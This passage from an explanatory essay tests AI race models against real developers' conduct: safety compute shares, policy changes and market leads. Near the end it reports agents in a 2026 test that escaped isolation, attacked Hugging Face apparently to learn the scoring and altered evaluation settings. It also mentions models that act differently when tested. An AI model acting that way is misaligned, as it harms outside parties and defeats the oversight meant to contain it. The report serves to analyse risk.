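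The Accord could still reduce danger by making labs devote more compute to safety. As an upper estimate, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. If the labs kept their research share at 50 percent, the disaster probability would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. Instead they raise it to 75 percent, the most the safety requirement allows, and the disaster probability falls only to 54 percent. Racing harder thus cancels about a quarter of the improvement, a mild form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues studied. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the disaster probability would be 4 percent.

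This is weaker evidence against the Accord than it may appear, because the model contains no audits. It can't show whether an auditor would catch a dangerous system before release, or whether audits would help by letting rivals see each other's restraint, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals might learn little about one another.

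### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's example |
| Disaster probability at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Number of labs | 3 | AI Futures Project's example |
| Disaster probability under strict regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's example |
| Research share at full speed | 50% | Gan's assumption |
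| Prize as a share of industry value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Sensitivity of the contest, κ | 0.075 | Gan's fit to the 50% research share |

Gan builds the full-speed path to match the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, then chooses κ so that three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research. These choices fix the baseline race at 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of disaster. Only the changes from that baseline, such as the fall in the chance of disaster to 53 percent with two labs, are results of the model.

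The fit determines only the product of κ and the prize share. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the same race would require a κ of 0.15, and a year's head start would multiply a lab's odds of winning by six instead of 2.5. Evidence on how long a technical lead keeps its commercial value could therefore test this part of the model, but Gan doesn't use any.

Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how well safety research works, which stretches the source. The AI Futures Project was describing a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Companies could meet the cap by slowing down, withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design. Gan instead produces the 40 percent with a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual level. To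 reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, which corresponds to 40 percent, each month of ordinary safety research must remove about 8 percent of all later hazard.

This probably overstates how productive early safety research is, because it also attributes the regulation's other effects to that research. If early safety research were three quarters as productive, racing labs would put 95 percent of their compute into research and the probability of disaster would be 89 percent. The common rule would still keep that probability to about 7 percent.

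Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continued, every disaster probability in the model would be too low, including the 6 percent under the common rule.

### Labs that choose speed but not safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team chooses its safety level and gains speed by lowering it. In Gan's model, labs choose only their speed, and Gan fixes their safety research at 5 percent of compute. Otherwise, a lab would shift all the compute it uses to serve customers into safety research, because serving customers adds nothing to its payoff. Gan's model can therefore show labs moving too fast, but not the temptation to neglect safety that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

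Holding safety spending fixed also leaves out some of the best policies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a single regulated lab that spends its first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the full-speed path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety. The disaster probability is 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the baseline.

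With the same 12-month delay, the best fixed research share leaves a 47 percent probability of disaster. How labs use the extra time can therefore matter more than whether they get one year or four. The drawback is that customers receive no service until the takeoff ends in month 30. A company with rivals and investors would be unlikely to choose that on its own, and Gan's race model doesn't show what would make it do so.

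### Where the fit fails

Gan finds that no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is less attractive. With a nine-month takeoff, extra exposure cancels more than half the benefit of extra safety knowledge. A lab whose rivals put 50 percent into research would then do better by slowing almost to a halt or racing as fast as it could, so 50 percent is not an equilibrium.

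This case is realistic, since the AI Futures Model's median forecasts for the same stretch run from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, the labs in a nine-month takeoff put 95 percent of their compute into research and finish in seven months, with a disaster probability of 77 percent. When Gan removes the contest first, it still accounts for 91 percent of the gap, so a short takeoff undermines the model's assumption about speed but not its main result.

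The fit also fails if the probability of disaster under strict regulation is above about 49 percent (the assumed value is 40 percent), or if state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger at full speed (the assumed value is 50 percent). Either change makes delay less attractive.

Finally, the fit fails if the disaster probability at full speed is below about 12 percent. At 10 percent, a month's delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard, less than the 0.75 percent labs require to accept the delay even without a contest, so impatience and the externality are enough to push them past the assumed speed. This limit affects the main result because the contest's share of the gap, when Gan removes the contest first, shrinks as the assumed danger falls. The share is 69 percent at a disaster probability of 25 percent, 35 percent at 15 percent, and zero at the limit.

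Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, below the limit. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so ones that did should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff would probably go well has no reason to accept Gan's finding that the contest causes most of the danger.

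## Do real AI developers fit the models' assumptions?

Gan's fitted parameters come from one forecasting group's worked example, but nearly all race models share the same basic assumptions. They assume that safety work slows developers down, that the first developer to finish gets most of the prize, that developers know the danger and respond to their rivals, and that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Since 2025, AI companies have revealed enough about their conduct to check some of these assumptions.

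### Does safety cost speed?

The most direct evidence is that companies have sometimes held back models. Anthropic told US securities regulators in October 2026 that it had delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up, as Gan reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

Developers also seem to spend little on safety. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. That estimate relies on best-effort labels and covers only research, which is one of the uses of the company's chips. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, calls investment in safety jobs a rounding error next to spending on making systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, Olson counted about 373 full-time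 safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count did not use a common definition of safety work.

These shares are far below what some people have asked for or promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to align superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

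A race model would predict low safety spending, but spending could also be low because safety is cheap or good safety researchers are scarce. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much sooner a company's next AI model would arrive if the company moved its safety staff and chips to capability research.

Gan's calculations suggest that the chips a lab frees by cutting safety research would, by themselves, save it little time. In Gan's model, a lab can raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of its compute without delaying any capability, by taking the difference from its customers. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service, and the probability of disaster falls from 75 to 58 percent. Taking the compute from capability research instead delays capabilities by only about three days for each percentage point. Extra safety research may therefore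 reduce a company's sales more than its speed. Lost sales could still slow the company later by leaving it less money for chips, but Gan's model leaves out this effect.

The cost of safety may also rise as AI improves. Anthropic (2026) says that the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, came at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that one company could afford the safeguards that later systems will need. One example is protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, which RAND considers "currently not possible". In the 2013 model, each point of safety sets every team back by the same amount, however capable its AI is. If Anthropic is right, no single amount fits both today's systems and future ones.

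### When safety makes a product better

A coding agent that deletes files or ignores instructions will lose customers, so some safety work helps a developer compete. Brundage made this point as part of an objection to the 2013 model. Suppose a team recovers half of the speed it gives up for safety because its products are more reliable. Each point of safety then lowers the team's score by only half a point, which has the same effect in the formulas as doubling µ. With two teams, e = 1 and public information, doubling µ from 2 to 4 lowers the disaster probability from 42 to 23 percent.

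Customers reward a company only for preventing failures they can see. If a fault spoils one task in a thousand, a model that handles 10 million tasks a day will fail 10,000 times daily, and the company will have to fix the fault. But a flaw with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 90 percent chance of causing none in ten years, so the company could leave it in place for a decade without losing a sale.

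Testing might reveal such a flaw first, but Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, probably reduces both everyday mistakes and the risk of losing control. But developers have much less commercial reason to prevent a loss of control than to prevent everyday mistakes, and race models are mostly about loss of control.

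### Does the first to arrive take most of the prize?

So far, no company has kept the market to itself by being first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several companies were still training competing models four years later. Computing power is also divided among several companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, although Google's cloud customers used much of its share. These figures don't show how far apart the companies' best models were.

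Limited capacity is one reason a leader may not capture the whole market. Anthropic says demand for its compute has historically exceeded its supply, and a company that can't serve every customer leaves some for its rivals. A follower can also expand quickly. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026.

But this evidence comes from ordinary products, and the prize in a race model comes at the end of the race. Gan's takeoff formulas show why a lead might matter more by then. A three-month lead amounts to only 4 percent of the distance from automated coding to superhuman AI at the start of the takeoff, but half the distance at the end, because progress is much faster by then. Whether that lead would win the prize depends on how easily rivals could copy or steal the leader's work, and we can't learn much about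 that from today's market.

Even the current gaps are hard to measure. Anthropic found that some of its models were clearly close to capability thresholds it had set in advance, but couldn't tell whether they had passed them. Rendall and colleagues write that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, so rival states may disagree about who is ahead. The public-information version of the 2013 model therefore describes the real race poorly. The private-information version may also assume too much knowledge, since developers don't fully know their own capabilities.

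### Do developers know the danger and respond to rivals?

Fudenberg and Koh quote statements that Hassabis and Amodei made at Davos in favour of a joint pause. These show that both men take the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence of what either company would do, because a company that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until the others slow down.

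Changes in company policy are better evidence. In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

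Besides competition, Anthropic pointed to unclear evidence about the risks and a political climate hostile to regulation. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the change but "doesn't seem wrong". Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The company changed its policy partly because of what it expected rivals to do. This supports the models' assumption that developers think about their rivals, but it doesn't show how a company reacts when a rival actually cuts safety.

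Anthropic's new commitments resemble strategies from the race models. They apply to AI that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Closest match in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed for safety while it has a significant lead | The leader in the 2013 race, which can afford more safety when its lead is larger |
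| Strong evidence that all such competitors have contained catastrophic risk | To match their safety, and delay until it can | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which each firm holds back while its rival does |
| A competitor close behind or ahead, with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause | Racing |

Anthropic does not commit to a course of action in the last situation, which is the most dangerous in most of the models. The first two promises also depend on strong evidence about rivals, which the company admits it will often lack. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see it.

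OpenAI has a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If OpenAI kept to these conditions, it would cut safety less than a team in the 2013 model would, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

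Companies sometimes copy each other's caution too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first policy. This is only modest evidence for a "race to the top", because a company gives up much less by writing a framework than by pausing.

Outside experts also think competition is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025. The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as before, and at no more than 10 percent if they adopted practical safety measures. These figures can't serve as disaster probabilities in a race model, because the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic.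 The survey also measured experts' beliefs about developers rather than developers' own beliefs.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Race models assume that developers are racing, so they can't provide evidence that a race exists. Critics worry that describing AI development as a race makes a race more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a story about a race between the United States and China has already taken hold in Washington. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 chapter.

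Talk can decide the outcome of a stag hunt, but it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt with D = 19, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 47 percent likely to pause. If speeches about winning the race lower that estimate from 60 to 40 percent, the state will start racing, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. The rival may then take this as proof that the speeches were right.

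Anthropic's change of policy is a mild example, because the company gave up a promise partly in response to a situation it only expected. Supporters of racing can reply that a real rival won't disappear if people stop talking about it, and that a state wrongly expecting restraint may fall behind. The criticism is therefore strongest where the evidence of a rival's intentions is weak. Talk can also slow a race, as the employees and executives who called for pacing in 2026 presumably hoped.

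### Does a disaster hurt everyone equally?

In most race models, a disaster is a single event that destroys everything for every developer. The AI incidents of 2026 were smaller, and the harm was uneven. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

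The attack harmed an outside company and OpenAI itself. Nothing suggests that it harmed OpenAI's main rivals, so this was not the shared loss in the models. OpenAI may have to pay for some of the damage. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A loss that falls on the developer is closer to the private setback in the evolutionary models of Han and colleagues, where only the careless player bears the loss.

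The assumption of equal harm is more plausible for a permanent loss of human control, but developers might still not weigh the whole loss. Saeri and colleagues found that experts consider AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing those risks. Suppose a disaster in the 2013 race model does nine times as much harm as winning does good. With two teams, µ = 2, public information and no payoff for the loser, the probability of disaster is 5 percent. It rises to 24 percent if each team expects to bear only a tenth of the harm.

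The agents at OpenAI carried out the break-in during a test. That fits *Racing to Ruin*, in which the danger comes from development, better than the version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model with hidden capabilities, in which only deployed systems create danger. Companies and governments could also learn from the incident, because nobody lost everything. A model in which the first disaster is also the last does not include such warnings.

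### Which parameters could anyone measure?

Contest sensitivity is probably the easiest to check, because companies' release dates and sales are on record. If sales follow the same rule as Gan's prize, a company that releases a comparable model three months before its only rival should get about 56 percent of their combined sales. Researchers could check this against past releases, though they would have to separate the effect of timing from those of price, quality and brand. The result would apply to ordinary AI products but might not hold for the final prize.

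The weight of capability, µ, can be only partly measured. It compares the spread in developers' speeds with the time that full safety would take. Suppose that without precautions, developers would finish at dates spread evenly over a year. Then µ is 2 if full safety takes six months and 0.5 if it takes two years. For two teams with e = 0.5 and public information, the probability of disaster is 23 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. Researchers can try to estimate the spread from the gaps between today's models, but nobody knows how long full safety would take or what it would consist of.

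Enmity depends on how decision-makers value outcomes that have never happened, but their spending gives some evidence. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company sells less computing power than customers would buy, because it wants to keep chips for research. It must therefore value research more than the sales it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals and part from having better products, and the company's accounts don't separate the two. The other part of enmity, how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, is a matter of judgement.

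The hazard is the hardest to measure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey the company cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. A developer that can misjudge the danger of its current systems is unlikely to know the hazard of systems that don't exist yet.

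The lack of a catastrophe so far is not very informative either. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent a month, there would be a 70 percent chance of avoiding one for three years. If most of the danger comes late in the takeoff, as in Gan's model, a long safe period before then would not be reassuring. Companies could count break-ins and other small incidents per hour of their agents' work, and a falling rate would be encouraging. But they would still have to guess how many small incidents there are for every catastrophe, and whether that ratio stays the same as AI becomes more capable.
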